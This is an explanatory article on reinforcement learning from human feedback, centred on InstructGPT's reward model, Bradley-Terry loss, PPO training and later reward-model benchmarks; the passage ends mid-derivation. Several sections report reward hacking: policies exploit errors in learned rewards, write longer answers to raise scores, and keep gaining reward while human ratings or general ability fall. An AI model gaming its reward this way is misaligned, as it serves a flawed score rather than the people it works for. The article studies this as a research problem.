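# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: the InstructGPT method and its dependence on a learned reward model

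## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People compare samples of the system's output, and a second network learns to predict which sample they would choose. Training then adjusts the system so that its outputs score highly with this second network. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked out the modern version in 2017 on video games and simulated robots. The best-known version comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

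### Why a model of web text does not reliably follow instructions

GPT-3 was trained on a huge collection of internet text with a single objective, which was to assign high probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. In an example reproduced by the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-3 received a request to explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old in a few sentences. Instead of an explanation, it produced four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution to a 6-year-old.

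This is a reasonable prediction, because a web page with that sentence on it could easily be a list of exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise. Jan Leike, who headed OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 continues the request as if it were on "a random webpage". Given the same request, InstructGPT produced a plain sentence about people who went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

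GPT-3 often had the ability to answer a question but did not use it reliably. Users could get answers from it with carefully built prompts, for instance by putting a few worked examples before the question. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered one question about a piece of computer code about half the time and otherwise did something else, such as continuing the question with multiple-choice options. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, describes the new training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and says this training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. On that view, the new training mostly changes which of its abilities the model uses to respond to a request.

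### Policy, reward and KL divergence

The obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which continues training the model to predict the next token, but on collected examples of good answers. This helps a lot, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described two limits in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The next-token objective does not distinguish between important errors, such as inventing a fact, and trivial ones, such as using a different synonym from the one in the example. It also pushes the model to imitate every example, including the poor ones.

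In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned high reward more probable. Nobody has to supply the correct action. The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In a video game, the policy maps what is on the screen to joystick moves. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The reward is one number for the finished response.

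Training on a reward can move a language model far from where it started, possibly until its text no longer reads as language. KL divergence is therefore also needed to measure how far the model has moved from the reference policy, the model from which reinforcement learning began.

Take the moon-landing request and pretend that only two responses exist, an explanation and a list of further requests. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives the explanation 0.9 and the list 0.1. For each response, divide the new probability by the old one and take the natural logarithm: ln(0.9/0.5) is about 0.59, and ln(0.1/0.5) is about −1.61. Then average the two, weighting each by its new probability:

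0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × (−1.61) ≈ 0.37

The policy's divergence from the reference policy is 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be zero if training had changed nothing. If the reference policy had given the explanation a probability of only 0.01, an increase to the same 0.9 would give a divergence of about 3.8 nats. The divergence therefore becomes large when the policy favours responses that the reference policy would almost never have produced.

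### The three steps of InstructGPT

The first step is to collect demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. These labelers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a web page for trying out the company's models. The labelers made up others, which was necessary at the start because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers. The resulting supervised fine-tuned model is both the starting point and the reference policy for the third step.

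In the second step, labelers judged responses instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked four to nine responses, generated by the project's models, from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training adjusts the network until the response the labeler ranked higher tends to get the higher number. The labelers didn't assign numbers themselves, and earlier experiments by some of the same researchers had shown that people find it hard to give consistent absolute scores and much easier to say which of two things is better.

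The third step is reinforcement learning, which uses about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. The policy produces a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. A penalty for KL divergence from the reference policy limits how far the policy moves. In principle, a laboratory can repeat the process by gathering rankings of the improved policy's responses, training a new reward model on them, and optimising again. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models, so their reward model learned mainly from the responses of earlier models than the one it later scored.

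### From Atari games to instructions, 2017–2022

Earlier systems had learned rewards from people's preferences, but only on small problems, often with features that researchers had designed by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to use the idea with deep neural networks, and were motivated by household tasks such as having a robot scramble an egg. It is hard to write a reward for this task as a function of the robot's sensors, though anyone can see whether the egg came out right. A person could in theory watch the robot and give it rewards directly, but this kind of reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to watch all of it would be too expensive.

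Their answer was to have people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour and let a network generalise to the rest. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips that were each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair, usually within five seconds. A network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

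Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the game's own score, apparently because labelers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, which the score did not reward. People tend to remember the demonstration in which a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which no one had a reward function. It learned from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the researchers' own time.

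The 2017 work was new in its scale. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing, so human judgement was no longer prohibitively expensive. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations to the comparisons, a combination that InstructGPT would also use. The paper also reported cases of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting an error in the learned reward.

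The move to language came with Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They started from GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, so the policy could already write before any reinforcement learning began, and they adopted the KL penalty from earlier work on dialogue to keep it writing recognisable English. Changing the style of a passage turned out to be cheap. With 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the aim was cheerful text and 86% when it was vivid description. (The researchers let the policy move 10 nats for the first and 6 for the second. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is some 22,000 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference policy, which gives an idea of how much movement the penalty still allows.)

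The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 labels, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in their summaries of news articles. Labelers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. Copying is also quick to check, so labelers who mainly looked for it could get through many summaries. The reward model appeared to have learned the labelers' choices quite well, but those choices did not match the researchers' intended standard of quality.

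Stiennon and colleagues treated this as a problem of data quality. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and kept checking the results. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). With much larger models and 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, the method now clearly beat plain imitation. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) trained with human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of the feedback-trained models' advantage came from their longer summaries, but most of it remained after correcting for length. This work also put the three steps in the order that InstructGPT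 kept, with supervised fine-tuning first.

Until InstructGPT, each reward model had covered one narrow task. InstructGPT used a single reward model to score everything OpenAI's customers asked for, including stories, lists of ideas, rewritten paragraphs, and answers to questions. Labelers had to infer from the prompt alone what its writer wanted. They preferred outputs from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and in January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers (in updated versions, with a slightly different training method).

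### A model of the labelers

Two gaps separate what a user wants from what the policy learns. The first is between the intended standard and the labelers' actual judgements, and it never closes completely. It produced the copied summaries of 2019. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a few dozen contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's written instructions and still disagreed on about 27% of comparisons.

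The second gap lies between the labelers and the reward model, and better instructions to labelers do not remove it. Stiennon and colleagues explained in 2020 that a reward model has limited capacity and is trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of text. It will therefore misjudge some responses. These errors do more than add noise, because the third step trains the policy to produce responses with high scores, whether or not they deserve them. No labeler reads the responses during that step. When the researchers optimised hard enough against an early reward model, its scores kept rising while people's opinion of the summaries fell. How far the policy's scores diverge from the labelers' judgments depends on the reward model's errors and how strongly training exploits them.

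## How human rankings become a reward model

### What OpenAI asked its labelers to reward

A reward model learns whatever patterns are in its labelers' choices, so it matters who the labelers were and what instructions they had. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors with a screening test. Candidates flagged passages that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or violent text, and ranked several responses to the same prompt. The researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and an average grade of 6, so OpenAI picked people partly because they already ranked responses as its own staff did.

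The demonstrations and the rankings cover rather different prompts. Labelers wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts used for demonstrations, while customers wrote four in five of the prompts used for rankings. In nearly half of their prompts, customers asked for a new piece of writing, and in another 11% they asked for ideas. Such requests have no single correct answer to check a response against, so a judgement about which response is better may be the only signal available.

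For each prompt, a labeler graded every response from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for particular faults such as harmful advice, and then ranked the responses. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality and later dropped the tied pairs from training. Labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test, and kept their work out of the training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have made labelers more consistent. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons in the training data to only one labeler each.

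The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when ranking responses for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers cared about most, first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse an instruction, which they left for later work. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one labelers used to evaluate the policy.

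Smaller instructions to labelers may also affect the reward model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that it hedged this way because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned that preference.

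### From a choice to a loss

The reward model starts out as a language model, whose last layer turns its internal representation of a text into a probability for every possible next token. OpenAI replaced that layer with one that outputs a single number, the text's score. The scores are meaningless at first, so training needs a rule that connects them with labelers' choices.

The rule comes from two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way of analysing paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeler prefers A is

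P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), which depends only on the difference between the two scores. The odds of preferring A (the probability of A divided by the probability of B) are e^(r(A) − r(B)), so the difference in scores, r(A) − r(B), is the log-odds of preferring A.

Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the labeler chose:

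loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(score of chosen response − score of rejected response))]

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2 to an explanation of the moon landing and 1 to a list of further requests. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the labeler prefers the explanation is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeler chose the explanation, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeler chose the list.

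| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability given to the labeler's choice | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Training widens the gap with a strength equal to the probability that the model assigned to the wrong response. This probability is 0.73 for a gap of −1 and only 0.05 for a gap of 3, so training mostly affects pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores closely.

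The gap doesn't grow without limit if labelers disagree. If 100 labelers compare the same two responses and 73 choose the explanation, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 1. A larger gap would raise the loss on the 27 dissenting choices by more than it lowered the loss on the other 73. In practice, a pair usually has only one label, so the network has to estimate these frequencies from choices between other, similar responses.

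The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the gap between two responses' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each gap is 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so under the model people must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real choices may not follow this pattern. People might even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

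### Why a ranking of nine responses counts as one example

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts must have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties.

The comparisons drawn from one ranking are far from independent. If a labeler ranks one terrible response last of nine, that response loses eight comparisons for the same reason. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the comparisons together as separate examples, and the reward model overfitted (it memorised particular responses instead of learning what made them better) after a single pass through the data. Each response could take part in as many as eight separate updates, which has much the same effect as training on the same text eight times.

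InstructGPT's training method reduces overfitting by putting all the comparisons from one prompt into a single batch element, so the network processes them together in one parameter update. The loss is averaged over the comparisons, which stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. This also takes less computation, since the network scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores for all 36 comparisons. Even with this method, going through the data more than once made the reward model worse on new comparisons.

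### Why the scores have no zero

Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the gaps between scores or the predicted preferences. You can even add 100 to the scores of all responses to one prompt and subtract 50 from the scores of all responses to another, because labelers only compare responses to the same prompt. So a poem that scores 4 is not necessarily a better response than an answer to a tax question that scores 2.

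*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, relates the reward model to logistic regression. The network turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in one 7-billion-parameter model), and the new last layer takes a weighted sum. Comparing two responses amounts to subtracting one list from the other, so whatever the lists have in common cancels out. If the lists are held fixed, training the last layer is ordinary logistic regression on the differences. OpenAI chose a zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0 before reinforcement learning began.

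### One small reward model for every policy

OpenAI trained a single reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it for policies of all sizes, including the one with 175 billion. A larger reward model could reach a lower loss on new comparisons, but its training was less stable. This instability mattered more because OpenAI also used the reward model's parameters to initialize the network that estimates expected reward in PPO. Using 175 billion parameters for both networks would also have greatly increased the computation required. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to policies as strong as those trained with larger ones.

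### How accurate the reward model was

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models learn more than the habits of particular labelers. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. This drop of under three percentage points suggests that the models mostly learned preferences the labelers shared, though all the labelers had passed the same test and followed the same instructions.

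InstructGPT's reward model predicted labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy, but no model could predict them all, because labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The best possible accuracy depends on how the disagreements are distributed. If every comparison were equally contested, each labeler would side with the majority about 84% of the time (the chance that two labelers agree is then 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%), and a model that always picked the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. If labelers were instead unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree about 73% of the time, but no model could be more than 73% accurate. The published figures fit both cases, so the reward model's accuracy could have been anywhere from almost the best possible to about 11 points below it.

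### What the comparisons leave undetermined

A reward model's accuracy on new comparisons from the same source is weak evidence of how well it scores other kinds of responses. The loss constrains scores only for responses that labelers compared. Other scores depend on how the network generalises, which depends partly on the language model it started from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by having reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

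The same tendency appeared across ten leading reward models and 54 wordings of the question. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then both families still differed from models built on Qwen. These tests used one-word answers, which are very different from the paragraphs a policy writes. Still, if reward models trained on identical comparisons give different scores, something other than the comparisons must be affecting those scores.

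The fit also hides disagreement between people. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.4 in favour of short answers, and a policy that maximises the score will give short answers to everyone. The gap would be the same if every user chose the short answer 60% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group.

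Larger models don't obviously fix this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify the response that suits a particular user. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in all three subject areas. In each area, a 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse than a 7-billion-parameter one from the same series.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. If 95 of 100 labelers prefer the same response, the gap between the two responses' scores should be about 2.9, whether they chose it for a slightly tidier layout or because the alternative contains a dangerous medical error. Reinforcement learning then averages these scores across prompts, so a gain in layout on one prompt can make up for a medical error on another. InstructGPT's labelers did grade responses from 1 to 7, which gives some indication of how strong their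 preferences were, but the loss uses only the order.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Reward models are still trained with nearly the same loss as in 2022, but the data have changed. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using only the Bradley-Terry loss. They used 26 million comparisons, at least twenty times as many as InstructGPT's rankings can have produced. People checked only a small part of the 26 million.

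The researchers began with 40 million comparisons from public collections. Human annotators verified a small set under a strict protocol that required them to check factual claims with a search engine and test code by running it. Language models then labeled more comparisons, using similar human-verified ones as examples. After each of eight rounds, the researchers looked for comparisons their current reward model got wrong and collected more like them. Once they had about a million, they filtered the remaining tens of millions automatically, using reward models and language models to decide which labels to trust.

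Human filtering appears to have contributed far more than filtering by language models. In a test on one round of this process, language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while people improved it by 2.3. The care people took also mattered. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who followed the full protocol raised it by 3.2. Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve the score. The developers made these measurements themselves, but the results are consistent with the 2020 work on summaries, in which better labeling fixed much of what had gone wrong the year before.

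Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, give their evaluation as text, often after written reasoning. They have not replaced reward models that output a single number, and *RRC* (2026) compares policies trained with both kinds.

Researchers usually score reward models on public benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) established the usual format, with prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each paired with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model got a point when it scored the chosen response higher. Within about a year the leading models scored 95%, but these results partly overstated how good the models were. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that Skywork had to remove 4,957 comparisons from an earlier training set because they overlapped with the benchmark's prompts.

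Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the test harder. Each of its 1,865 prompts comes with several responses, and in most of the benchmark the reward model has to give its highest score to the only good one of four, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations that had not been published before. The benchmark covers six areas:

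- factual accuracy;
- precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u;
- mathematics;
- safety, meaning when to comply and when to refuse;
- focus, or staying on the subject of the question;
- ties, where several answers are equally good.

The ties test the size of the gaps between scores. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

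Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked first in the published table with 84.1%, ahead of much larger general-purpose models acting as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%). The Skywork model scored 98.4% on focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Its developers reported 86.5% for an experimental version also trained on comparisons they had previously discarded, with the labels reversed.

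The gap between 84.1% and InstructGPT's 72.4% doesn't measure how much reward models have improved at predicting people's preferences, because most of the correct answers in RewardBench 2 rest on some check of correctness, such as a program that looks for the letter u. The same Skywork model scored 77.3% on the human-preference part of the benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). That score is a closer comparison, but still a rough one, because the people and prompts differ from OpenAI's.

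### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts a better policy

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of its performance in best-of-n sampling. In this method, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training of the language model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per prompt across seven sets of tasks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks.

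The results were different for reinforcement learning. The same researchers used PPO to train policies against 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of about the same quality, near 60, provided that they suited the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they had started from a different model than the policy had. This could happen even when both descended from the same Llama base model but had gone through different fine-tuning. Results also fell when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than PPO used.

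One likely reason for the contrast is that best-of-n sampling closely resembles the benchmark, since the reward model picks from a handful of responses by an unchanged model. During reinforcement learning, the policy's responses keep changing, and the reward model scores text that its training data may not cover.

Other groups, using different benchmarks and models, have also found only a weak link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* even reported a negative correlation between the two among the top models on the original benchmark. In *R-Align* (2026), two generative reward models with similar benchmark accuracy were each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one of the resulting policies collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code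 and instruction-following.

Whether a policy counts as better also depends on the test. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a Llama policy trained against an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model rose from 23.7 to 50.6 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval but fell from 42.3 to 39.2 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

The size of the reward model may matter more than OpenAI's early experiments suggested. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that the largest reward model tested, with 72 billion parameters, produced the policy with the best style-corrected score on Arena-Hard. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers. Scores on the original RewardBench helped somewhat in choosing between reward models, but vulnerability to this kind of exploitation mattered more.

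Accuracy is a flawed measure partly because it counts every mistake equally. Misordering two responses the policy would almost never write lowers accuracy as much as misordering two it writes constantly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures that weight mistakes by how much they harm training. These usually track the quality of the trained policy better than accuracy does, although the correlation can still be weak. Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely a reward model spreads its scores, which affects how fast a policy learns, or whether its ranking stays the same when only the wording changes.

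Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. They advise developers to train a new reward model using the top-ranked model's recipe, instead of simply downloading that model. The training should start from the same model as the policy and use the kinds of prompts the policy will receive.

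## How the policy is trained against the reward model

OpenAI trained the policy against the finished reward model, whose parameters it held fixed. Training ran for about 500 rounds of 512 responses each. The policy therefore produced about 256,000 responses to the 31,000 customer prompts, or roughly eight per prompt.

### One round of training

The policy generates a response one token at a time, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Training depends on this variety because PPO can only reinforce what the policy has generated.

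The reward model scores only the finished response. No user replies to it, and the next prompt is unrelated. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where each pull gives one payout and doesn't affect the next.

Training then subtracts a KL penalty from the reward for each token. The penalty is the token's log-ratio (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's) times a coefficient β, which was 0.02 for InstructGPT. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference policy gives it 0.2, the penalty is 0.02 × ln 3, or about 0.022 points of reward. These penalties add up over the response, so a response whose log-ratios total 10 nats loses 0.2 points. A token that is less probable under the policy than under the reference policy slightly increases the reward, but the total penalty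 averaged over the policy's responses is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so PPO needs an estimate of the reward to expect for each prompt. The value function, a network that started as a copy of the reward model, provides this estimate. It predicts the remaining reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. The advantage of a response is the reward it received minus the reward the value function predicted.

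Suppose the value function predicts a reward of 0.5 for the moon-landing prompt. The policy writes an explanation that the reward model scores at 1.2, and the KL penalty subtracts 0.2, leaving a reward of 1.0. This is 0.5 more than predicted, so the advantage is 0.5 and PPO makes the response more probable. If the prediction had been 1.5, the advantage would have been −0.5, and PPO would have made the same response less probable.

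PPO actually needs an advantage for each token, and the value function's changing predictions supply one. If the prediction jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 when the policy opens with "People went to the moon", that opening deserves much of the credit. For each token, calculate

δ = reward at this token + prediction after it − prediction before it

The reward at most tokens is just the KL penalty. The reward model's score is added at the last token, after which the value function's prediction is zero because no more reward follows. InstructGPT used generalised advantage estimation, in which each token has a δ, equal to its reward plus the change in the prediction. A token's advantage is its own δ plus the δ of every later token, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each step ahead. When λ is 0, the advantage is just the token's own δ. When λ is 1, it is all the reward from that token onwards minus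 the prediction before it. A low λ makes the estimate depend heavily on the value function, which may be wrong, while a high λ makes it depend on how one particular response turned out.

### The clipped update

In the simplest method for training such a policy, each token's log-probability goes up or down in proportion to its advantage. The trouble is that the advantages come from responses written by the policy as it was before the update, and they become less reliable as the policy changes. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that several updates on the same data often changed the policy destructively. Their remedy was to maximise, for each token,

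min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here A is the token's advantage, and ρ is the token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2.

If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it and its advantage is positive, the expression rises with the token's probability up to 0.12 and then stays flat, so a further increase gains nothing. With a negative advantage, the gains from lowering the probability stop at 0.08. Clipping only removes gains, so if the probability of a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.07, for example because of updates for other tokens, the minimum is the unclipped term and training still pushes the probability back up.

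Schulman and colleagues tested clipping and a KL penalty on seven simulated robots, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. With neither method, the average score was −0.39, because one robot did far worse than random. Clipping with ε = 0.2 gave an average of 0.82. Penalising KL divergence from the previous policy also worked, but the best version averaged 0.74.

Clipping probably mattered less for InstructGPT than for these robots. OpenAI split each batch of 512 responses into eight groups of 64 and used each group for one update, whereas Schulman and colleagues went through each batch several times. On the first of the eight updates, the current policy is still the one that generated the responses, so ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect.

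In InstructGPT, clipping and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves. Clipping compares the policy with itself at the start of the round, so small changes could still add up to a change of any size over 500 rounds. The KL penalty limits this total change by comparing the policy with the reference policy, which never changes.

### The full objective

Ouyang and colleagues write the goal of the third step as one quantity to maximise. In slightly simplified notation, it is

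objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β ln( π_φ(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ ln π_φ(z) ]

- φ stands for the policy's parameters, which training adjusts.
- x is a customer's prompt and y is the policy's response to it.
- r_θ(x, y) is the reward model's score, and θ stands for the reward model's parameters, which stay fixed.
- π_φ(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the reference policy gives to it.
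- β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.02.
- z is a passage from the data on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-3, and π_φ(z) is the probability that the policy gives to that passage.
- γ, the weight of this last term, is 27.8.
- E means an average, taken over prompts and the policy's own responses in the first term and over passages in the second.

PPO's clipped expression doesn't appear because it is a way of approaching this goal in small steps. Another optimiser could pursue the same objective.

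### Why OpenAI added pretraining text

OpenAI's researchers added the last term because reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the policy worse at other tasks. They call this decline an alignment tax, and worried that people would prefer models without this training if the tax were large. They compared models trained without the term, called PPO, with models trained with it, called PPO-ptx. "InstructGPT" normally means the PPO-ptx models.

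The figures below, from Ouyang and colleagues, are for 175-billion-parameter models given a few worked examples before each question. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, and BLEU is a similar measure for translations.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
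| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, picking the sensible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Reinforcement learning caused most of the drop in scores on the first three benchmarks, and the pretraining term reversed most of it. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered scores in translation and on HellaSwag. The recovery looks less complete when the models get no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scores 27.5 on DROP, the supervised model 15.8 and the PPO-ptx model 15.2, so the pretraining term didn't recover what supervised fine-tuning had lost on that test.

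To add the pretraining term, OpenAI took eight passages of pretraining text for every response in reinforcement learning, computed the gradient that would make those passages more probable, multiplied it by a coefficient γ of 27.8, and added it to PPO's gradient. This doubled the training time. The exact value of γ barely affected labelers' ratings.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising β, which keeps the policy closer to where it began, instead of adding the pretraining term. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference policy, they went up to β = 2, a hundred times the usual value. The scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, and the reward dropped a great deal. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the policy's responses to customers' prompts, so it hardly constrains the policy on reading tests that look nothing like those prompts,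 whereas the pretraining term trains on varied text directly.

### The policy that the objective favours

Without the pretraining term, the objective has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Consider a single prompt, and write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y, π_ref(y) for the reference policy's, and r(y) for the score. The aim is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

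Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

where Σ means a sum over all possible responses. Define a new policy π* by multiplying each reference probability by e^(r(y)/β) and dividing by whatever number makes the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

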